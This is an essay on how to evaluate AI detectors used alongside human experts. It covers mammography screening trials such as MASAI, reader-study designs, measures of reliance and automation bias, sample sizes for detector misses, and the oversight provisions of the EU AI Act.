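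The editorial *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. The researchers applied the AI to past examinations, so no radiologist worked with AI triage in the study. ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half* reports that randomised trials are under way in Norway, Australia and the UK.

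### Why MASAI and the planted-error experiments can both be right

In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, yet radiologists in MASAI did better with AI. The most important difference between the two studies is how often the AI was wrong. In MASAI, nearly 49,000 women had scores of 1 to 9, and almost all of them were healthy. Even if the AI had given such a score to one in ten of the 420 known cancers in the AI group, a radiologist would have seen one only about once in every 1,200 readings of low-scoring exams.

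MASAI's radiologists could therefore have been just as easy to mislead without this showing up in the results. Even if low scores had caused them to miss ten cancers they would otherwise have found, the trial would still have reported 76 more cancers found, because the gains elsewhere would have outweighed the loss.

The software was also better than early CAD, or at least less distracting. Early CAD put about two marks on the average woman's mammograms, whereas MASAI's AI put none on mammograms with scores below 8. Radiologists can more easily take marks seriously when they appear less often. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may also have come to trust the AI more as they learned which of the women they recalled had cancer. The increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial, which fits this explanation but could also be due to chance.

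The workflow also protected radiologists from some of the AI's influence. They first searched the images without the AI's marks, so a misplaced mark could not misdirect that search, and a second radiologist read the mammograms with the highest scores. But when a cancer received a low score, only one radiologist read the mammogram, and that radiologist could see the reassuring score from the beginning.

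Planted-error experiments measure how much a wrong verdict influences an expert, whereas MASAI compared an entire AI-assisted screening procedure with two radiologists working without AI. The procedure changed the number of readers and also showed them scores and marks, so the trial's results don't show how much each change contributed. MASAI also had no group in which AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists using the AI did better or worse than the AI would have done by itself.

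Radiologists found more of most types of cancer with AI, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 with AI, 40 without), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. This hints that radiologists might miss some of these cancers when they use AI, though the difference could be chance, and Hernström and colleagues cite earlier work that does not suggest that AI gives these cancers unusually low scores.

The researchers could look for such losses by running the AI on the control group's stored mammograms, which it has never scored. They could then compare the share of low-scoring cancers that two radiologists found without seeing the score with the share that one radiologist found after seeing it. A lower share with AI would show that the new arrangement fails some women even though it does better on average. The cause could be either that the low score reassured the radiologist or that there was no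 second reader.

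## What an evaluation of a detector with an expert should measure

MASAI could not show whether experts improve or worsen a detector's results. To find out, researchers need to compare four conditions on the same cases. In the first, experts judge the cases alone. In the second, the detector classifies them alone. In the third, experts judge them while seeing the detector's output as they would at work. In the fourth, a simple rule, fixed in advance, combines the results of the first two.

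| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Expert with detector against expert alone | Does the detector help the expert? |
| Expert with detector against detector alone | Does the expert improve on the detector? |
| Rule against the better of the two alone | Do the expert and the detector make different mistakes? |
| Expert with detector against the rule | How much accuracy does the expert lose by doing the combining? |

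The fourth condition takes no extra reading time, because researchers can calculate it from the first two. Berger and colleagues, for example, tested their tie-breaking rule by pairing each unaided person with every other person who had judged the same case. Measuring the detector alone takes even less work, yet many published studies leave it out. This measurement should use the version and threshold the experts will see.

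### Which expert reads which case, and when

In a fully crossed multi-reader study, every expert reads every case both with and without the detector, so differences in expert skill and case difficulty do not bias the comparison. The analysis still has to account for variation among experts and cases, because even thousands of readings by two experts are weak evidence of how a third expert would perform.

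The order of the readings can bias the results of this design. In the reader study in *AD-CARE* (2026), neurologists and radiologists diagnosed 100 possible cases of Alzheimer's disease without an AI agent, then the same 100 with it later that day. Any improvement could come from the AI or from seeing the cases again. The usual remedy is to vary the order of the conditions and separate them with a washout period, a break long enough for experts to forget the cases. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (2025), two radiologists read 100 scans, a random selection of them with AI, then read them again about 40 days later with the conditions swapped. Each expert should also get the cases in a different random order, so that tiredness doesn't always affect the same ones.

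A washout period lets experts forget particular cases, but it does not undo lasting effects on their skill, which could distort the crossover trials proposed for colonoscopy.

An evaluation can also avoid the memory problem by never showing an expert the same case twice. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) divided 45 cases among 15 readers. Each reader did three cases alone, three with a general language model and three with a specialised agent, and each case appeared once under every condition. This design needs no washout, but it compares different people's readings of the same case. A split-plot design also gives each reader different cases. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026), a study of image quality, used it to cover 640 cases with four readers, who had time for only 160 each. The design covers more cases when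 expert time is limited, which helps when the interesting cases are rare, but it is a poor way to compare experts with each other.

### The table of changed judgments

To see why a pair does well or badly, researchers need to know whether the expert's first judgment, the detector's verdict and the final decision were each right. They should also separate cases with a target from cases without one. Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, 200 of them with a target. The detector has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, while the expert alone has a hit rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 10%.

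| Before the final decision | Target cases | Finally found | Target-free cases | Finally cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 150 | 150 | 688 | 688 |
| Only the detector right | 30 | 20 | 72 | 32 |
| Only the expert right | 10 | 6 | 32 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 176 | 800 | 744 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

errors corrected = (20 + 32) / (30 + 72) = 51%

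correct views abandoned = (4 + 8) / (10 + 32) = 29%

detector misses caught = 6 / (10 + 10) = 30%

detector false alarms dismissed = 24 / (32 + 8) = 60%

Researchers also call the share of errors corrected "relative AI reliance" and the share of correct views kept, here 71%, "relative self-reliance". The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists both among the common measures but finds limited consensus on which to use.

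Here are the results for all four conditions when a second expert settles disagreements. The calculation assumes that the second expert is as good as the first, both on cases the detector gets right and on those it gets wrong.

| | Expert alone | Detector alone | Expert with detector | Tie-breaking rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 94.0% | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| Hit rate | 80% | 90% | 88% | 90% |
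| False alarm rate | 10% | 5% | 7% | 2.7% |
| d′ | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Criterion c | +0.22 | +0.18 | +0.15 | +0.33 |
| Detector misses caught | 50% | 0% | 30% | 25% |

The expert alone found 10 of the 20 targets that the detector missed, but found only 6 of them when working with the detector. The rule is the most accurate of the four and catches even fewer. A study that compared only the first and third columns and left out the last row would look like a clear success, because accuracy, hit rate and false alarm rate all improve with the detector.

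Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that two comparisons determine whether a pair beats both of its members, provided the expert never changes a verdict that the detector shares. The pair beats the expert if the expert switches from a wrong verdict to a right one more often than the reverse. Here the counts are 52 and 12, so the pair beats the expert. The pair beats the detector if the expert overrules the detector more often when it is wrong than when it is right. Here those counts are 30 and 50, so the pair does worse than the detector.

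They also counted these outcomes in seven sets of clinical data, in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the published counts.

| Task | Errors corrected | Correct views abandoned | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 16% | 9% | 76% | 80% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 41% | 14% | 59% | 70% | 66% |
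| Bleeding risk, bowel video | 37% | 15% | 73% | 83% | 78% |
| Inflammation, small bowel | 34% | 15% | 78% | 81% | 80% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 34% | 22% | 83% | 80% | 84% |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 36% | 77% | 73% | 80% |
| Spinal X-rays | 81% | 10% | 79% | 78% | 88% |

The pair outperformed both the doctors and the AI alone only in the last three studies. In the other four, when the AI was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their view about 85% of the time or more. The pairs fell short because the doctors also rejected between 59% and 84% of the AI's advice when it could have corrected them. Campagner and colleagues attribute these four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes the doctors' willingness to correct it, but their counts suggest something closer to the opposite. The endoscopists judging colorectal lesions abandoned correct views more often than any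 other group, and still gained from the AI.

Some of these changes of mind had nothing to do with the AI. In the colorectal study, the endoscopist and the AI were both wrong in 1,371 readings, yet the final answer was right in 245 of them. The AI's agreement gave the endoscopists no reason to switch, so they had presumably answered differently the second time. Some of the apparent corrections must also have happened without the AI's influence. A control group that judges every case twice without a detector would show how many.

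*A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) has the same problem, though it is otherwise a good example to follow. It counts the misses and false alarms that AI "rescued" separately from those it "induced". But it defines both by comparing each expert's readings with and without AI, regardless of the AI's output for the case, so the counts include experts' ordinary inconsistency between readings.

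Asking for a first judgment may also change the behaviour researchers want to measure. The veterinary radiologists who recorded a diagnosis first hardly ever revised it, so a table built from their answers would not describe colleagues who see the AI's output immediately. Researchers can check for this by asking for a first judgment in a random half of the readings. If the final decisions are equally accurate in both halves, and follow the detector equally often, the table probably describes normal use.

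### What accuracy leaves out

In the invented test, the criterion hardly moves when the expert gets the detector, so the improvement comes from better discrimination. That conclusion relies on the usual assumption that the evidence varies equally for targets and non-targets. Buser considers an alternative measure, dₐ, more valid for baggage X-rays:

dₐ = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false alarm rate)]

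Here s is the spread of the evidence for non-targets divided by the spread for targets, and it is about 0.6 in baggage screening. The choice between d′ and dₐ can matter when screeners become stricter but no more skilled. If their false alarm rate fell from 16% to 2.3% and s were 0.6, d′ would rise by about 0.4, which would look like an improvement in skill, while dₐ would stay the same.

An evaluation should also compare the pair's d′ with the highest d′ the pair could reach. In the invented test, the best combination of expert and detector would reach 3.6 if their errors were independent. The actual maximum is lower because the expert, working alone, finds 83% of the targets that the detector finds but only 50% of those it misses. The rule's 3.2 is not the maximum for one expert either, because the rule uses two experts.

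Decision time should run from when the case appears to when the expert submits an answer, and it should include any second reader's time. An overall average is less useful than separate times for the cases that the detector flags and the cases that it passes as clear. If experts speed up only on the cases passed as clear, they may be checking those less.

Researchers should also report how much experts differ. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025), eight sleep specialists marked brief disturbances in recordings of sleeping patients. They agreed more with each other when they used AI. Agreement is usually welcome, but experts can agree because they copy the same mistakes from the detector. Researchers could check for this by counting the targets that every expert missed, with and without the detector. The specialists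 scored better with AI against the clinical standard that the researchers had used to train it. That standard favours anyone who follows the AI, so Kraft and colleagues also used a second one, a consensus of several annotators.

Recording the expert's confidence in each decision is useful if researchers compare it with accuracy. They can do this by calculating an AUC, the probability that the expert was more confident in a randomly chosen correct decision than in a randomly chosen wrong one. If the AUC is near 0.5, confidence doesn't help identify which decisions need a second look. Questionnaires about trust cannot replace this comparison. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that people may report high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

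Finally, an evaluation should weight misses and false alarms by how harmful each is, and count them at the prevalence found in practice. In the Swedish mammogram experiment, the software lowered the hit rate by 6 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 18. Half of the women had cancer, so the software prevented three false alarms for each additional miss, and it did more harm than good if a miss was more than three times as bad as a false alarm. If the same rates held in ordinary screening, where 0.5% of women have cancer, the software would prevent about 600 false alarms for each additional miss. The rates would not stay the same, but the example shows how misleading a total from a test set can be.

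### Separating poor reliance from poor discrimination

An expert can follow a detector too often or too rarely, or follow it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) distinguish the losses these two kinds of mistake cause in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They define reliance as the share of disagreements in which the final decision matches the AI's. They compare the real expert with two imaginary ones. The first knows how likely the human and the AI are to be right in each case and always follows the one more likely to be right. The second knows just as much but has to follow the AI as often as the real expert did.

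The detector that is right in 93% of cases and the expert who is right in 84% disagree in 2,076 of 10,000 cases. Suppose the expert has seen something definite in 500 of these and is right in 400 of them, and the detector is right in 1,388 of the other 1,576.

| | Share of disagreements in which the detector prevails | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal expert | 76% | 96.0% |
| Ideal expert held to the real expert's reliance | 50% | 91.9% |
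| Real expert, who yields at random | 50% | 88.5% |

The gap between the first two rows, 4.1 percentage points, is the reliance loss. The remaining 3.4 points are the discrimination loss. Encouraging the expert to trust the detector more could recover the first but not the second, which requires some way of telling when the detector is likely to be wrong. (To compare studies, Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the most that an ideal expert could gain over the better party alone, which is 3 points here.)

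They applied the measure to three published experiments. In one, people answered questions from a law school entrance test with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected over-reliance. People did follow the AI more often than an ideal user would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the gap between them and an ideal user came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, even an ideal user would barely have beaten the AI alone, so the experiment had almost no chance of finding complementarity, however well people used the AI.

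In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, and some had to answer before they saw the AI's prediction. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that an ideal user could have done better in one group than in the other, so similar accuracy does not prove that the groups used the AI equally well.

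The measure's weak point is its estimate of how well an ideal expert would perform. Because every X-ray or text is different, a calculation that uses the results to determine whether the detector or the expert was right in each case will make the ideal expert look perfect. Guo and colleagues group similar cases to get a more cautious estimate, and researchers who use the measure should report both figures.

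### How many detector misses a test needs

The share of a detector's misses that experts catch is the most direct measure of human oversight, and the hardest to estimate. If the share is p in a sample of n misses, its 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]. The margin is widest when p is 50%, and evaluators then need 96 misses to bring it down to 10 percentage points. The detector in the earlier screening example misses 6 targets per 10,000 cases, so collecting 96 misses would require 160,000 cases, or 1,600 working days for an expert who reads 100 a day. The same detector produces 96 false alarms in under 2,000 cases. Evaluators can therefore soon learn how experts treat false alarms by observing ordinary work, but will learn very little about how they treat misses.

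Having more experts read the same misses adds less information than the number of readings suggests, because a target that is hard for one expert is usually hard for the others. If m experts read each miss and the correlation between their results is r, the effective number of independent readings is the total number of readings divided by 1 + (m − 1)r. If ten experts each read the same ten misses and r is 0.3, their 100 readings are equivalent to about 27 independent ones, and the margin of error is 19 percentage points.

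Researchers can instead run the detector on old cases with known outcomes and select targets it misses for the test set. Enriching the set this way distorts the overall hit rate. In the invented test, the pair finds 94% of the targets that the detector finds and 30% of those it misses, for an overall hit rate of 88%. If the detector had missed half of the targets in the set, the same behaviour would give a hit rate of 62%. Researchers can correct this by weighting the 94% and the 30% by how often the detector finds and misses targets in real use, but weighting cannot correct for experts who behave differently because targets or detector errors are unusually common in the test.

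A test set of old cases can also make human oversight look better than it is. A hospital knows about a cancer that the detector missed only if a radiologist found it or it caused symptoms later. If radiologists found most of these known cancers, the detector's misses in the test set will mainly be ones that experts are good at catching.

### Hidden tests in live work

An organisation can also hide test items among real cases, as airports do with images of fictional weapons. Planting one target that the detector misses in every 100 cases would provide 96 misses in 9,600 cases rather than in 160,000. But prevalence would rise from 0.6% to about 1.6%, and experts would encounter the detector's misses about 18 times as often as usual, which might well make them more careful than usual.

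Buser studied how reliably such tests measure individual screeners, using four years of data from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and 1.2 million projected threats. About 100 threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that two such sets of results would correlate at about 0.7. That is adequate for a first impression, but Buser recommends at least 0.8 if a poor score has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining.

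The number needed also grew over time, from 92 threats in the first half-year to 205 in the eighth. Screeners had got better at finding the projected threats, so they differed less from one another, which made the differences harder to measure. Buser advises replacing some of the images regularly, perhaps 10% a year, so that screeners don't memorise them.

Buser checked the scores against 1,194 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more projected threats also caught more real ones. But overall they did better on projected threats than on real ones, and Buser cites work in which a third of projected images looked unrealistic, so screeners may sometimes notice that an image is projected rather than recognise the weapon. An evaluation that reports a hit rate on planted threats should also report the false alarm rate.

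In a test of a detector paired with an expert, a planted item has to look realistic to both. If the detector reacts to the edge of a pasted image, the test shows how screeners respond to verdicts they would never see at work.

### Monitoring after introduction

Monitoring covers the real cases, experts and pressures that a reader study leaves out. At a minimum, an organisation should log the detector's version, its verdict, the final decision, the time taken and, later, the outcome. It can then notice when the detector gets worse or when experts start to accept more of its verdicts.

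Outcomes are the hardest part to measure, because a cancer that both the radiologist and the detector missed stays unknown until it causes symptoms or another test finds it. Having a second expert re-read a random sample of cleared cases would find few of these cancers, because 1,000 cases cleared by the detector in the screening example would contain fewer than one miss on average. Sampling cases just below the detector's threshold would probably find more, but it would overlook cancers that the detector scored far below the threshold. Linking the log to a cancer registry is slower but covers everyone.

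A log also doesn't record what the experts would have decided alone. Withholding the detector's verdict in a small random share of cases would provide this information. In medicine this needs ethical approval, and experts who are used to the detector may work differently when they don't see its verdict.

### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance on computer-assisted detection in radiology, first issued in 2012, recommended studies that compare clinicians' performance with and without the software. Such studies answer the first of the four questions. But a clinician and detector can pass this test together and still do worse than the detector alone, and a reader study of ordinary size contains too few of the detector's misses to show how clinicians handle them.

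DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline for early clinical studies of AI that supports decisions, comes closer to the table of changed judgments. It recommends that researchers report how far users agreed with the AI, and where and why they departed from its advice. But as a reporting guideline, it does not require researchers to run any particular test.

Five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published a joint statement, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). They want hospitals to check an AI's accuracy on their own patients before introducing it, and to watch for drift afterwards. They say results may depend on whether the AI reads before, alongside or after the radiologist, or is used for triage. They also warn that automation bias may be worse when radiologists are tired or short-staffed,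 which is a good reason to test experts under a normal workload. But both accuracy checks test only the AI, so a hospital could do them without learning how its radiologists use it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must enable these people to understand the system's limits, override it, and stay aware that they may trust its output too readily. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in policing and border control. The second check is much less useful if both people have seen the system's answer before they look at the faces.

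Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the law requires awareness of automation bias but does not require reducing the bias. A provider might therefore try to comply by adding a paragraph to the manual. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the article on human oversight as requiring measures that work, because under its wording oversight must be effective. The duty falls on the provider, who controls the display, but the organisation that uses the system controls workload and training.

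A violation would be hard to prove because a single wrong decision rarely shows bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as the time spent on each decision. They also warn that providers may design systems that people overrule too readily. Such systems would score well on a test that counted only how often experts accept wrong verdicts, so an evaluation must also count how often experts reject correct ones.

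None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. According to the law firm Steptoe, a 2026 amendment postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and criminal justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Medical devices are in the second group, and the law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that the amendment kept them under the high-risk rules.

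The technical standards that should explain how to comply are also late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and there is still time for that. A standard could also require a table of changed judgments, with the detector's misses and false alarms counted separately.

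### Testing detectors that keep changing

The main practical objection to evaluating detectors this way is that it takes too long. The first women entered MASAI in April 2021, and the final results appeared in January 2026. A company may release several versions of its software in that time, and a deepfake detector can be out of date within months. Multi-reader studies are also difficult and expensive, as Brady and colleagues acknowledge. If every update had to wait for such a study, experts would go on using a worse detector, and its errors would also harm people.

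After a detector is updated, researchers can run the new version on stored cases overnight and have experts read only the cases whose verdicts changed, with the new verdicts shown. If 40 verdicts change in a set of 1,000 cases, ten experts need 400 readings instead of 10,000. This assumes that experts treat the unchanged verdicts as before, which is reasonable for a minor update but less so if the display changes or the detector improves so much that experts stop checking it.

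A small test can also concentrate on the detector's misses. If eight experts each read the same 50 misses, mixed with 250 other cases, their 400 readings of misses carry about as much information as 129 independent readings, at the correlation of 0.3 used above. The margin of error is then about 9 percentage points, but eight experts are too few to show much about how experts vary. Reading the 300 cases with the detector, and again without it after a washout period, would take each expert perhaps a few days.

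Kraft and colleagues show that professionals can take part in a test of this size. Their eight specialists each worked through about twelve hours of recordings, and the study compared no AI, AI without explanations and AI with explanations. The AI's marks appeared either from the start or only as a check at the end. Explained marks shown as a final check improved the detection of individual events by a median of about 30% over unexplained ones, but the final check took longer, and most specialists preferred help from the start. A test of the AI alone would not have revealed these differences. Eight people are too few to measure how often a rare and serious error gets through, so an organisation would still need hidden test items or records from many thousands of real cases to measure that.
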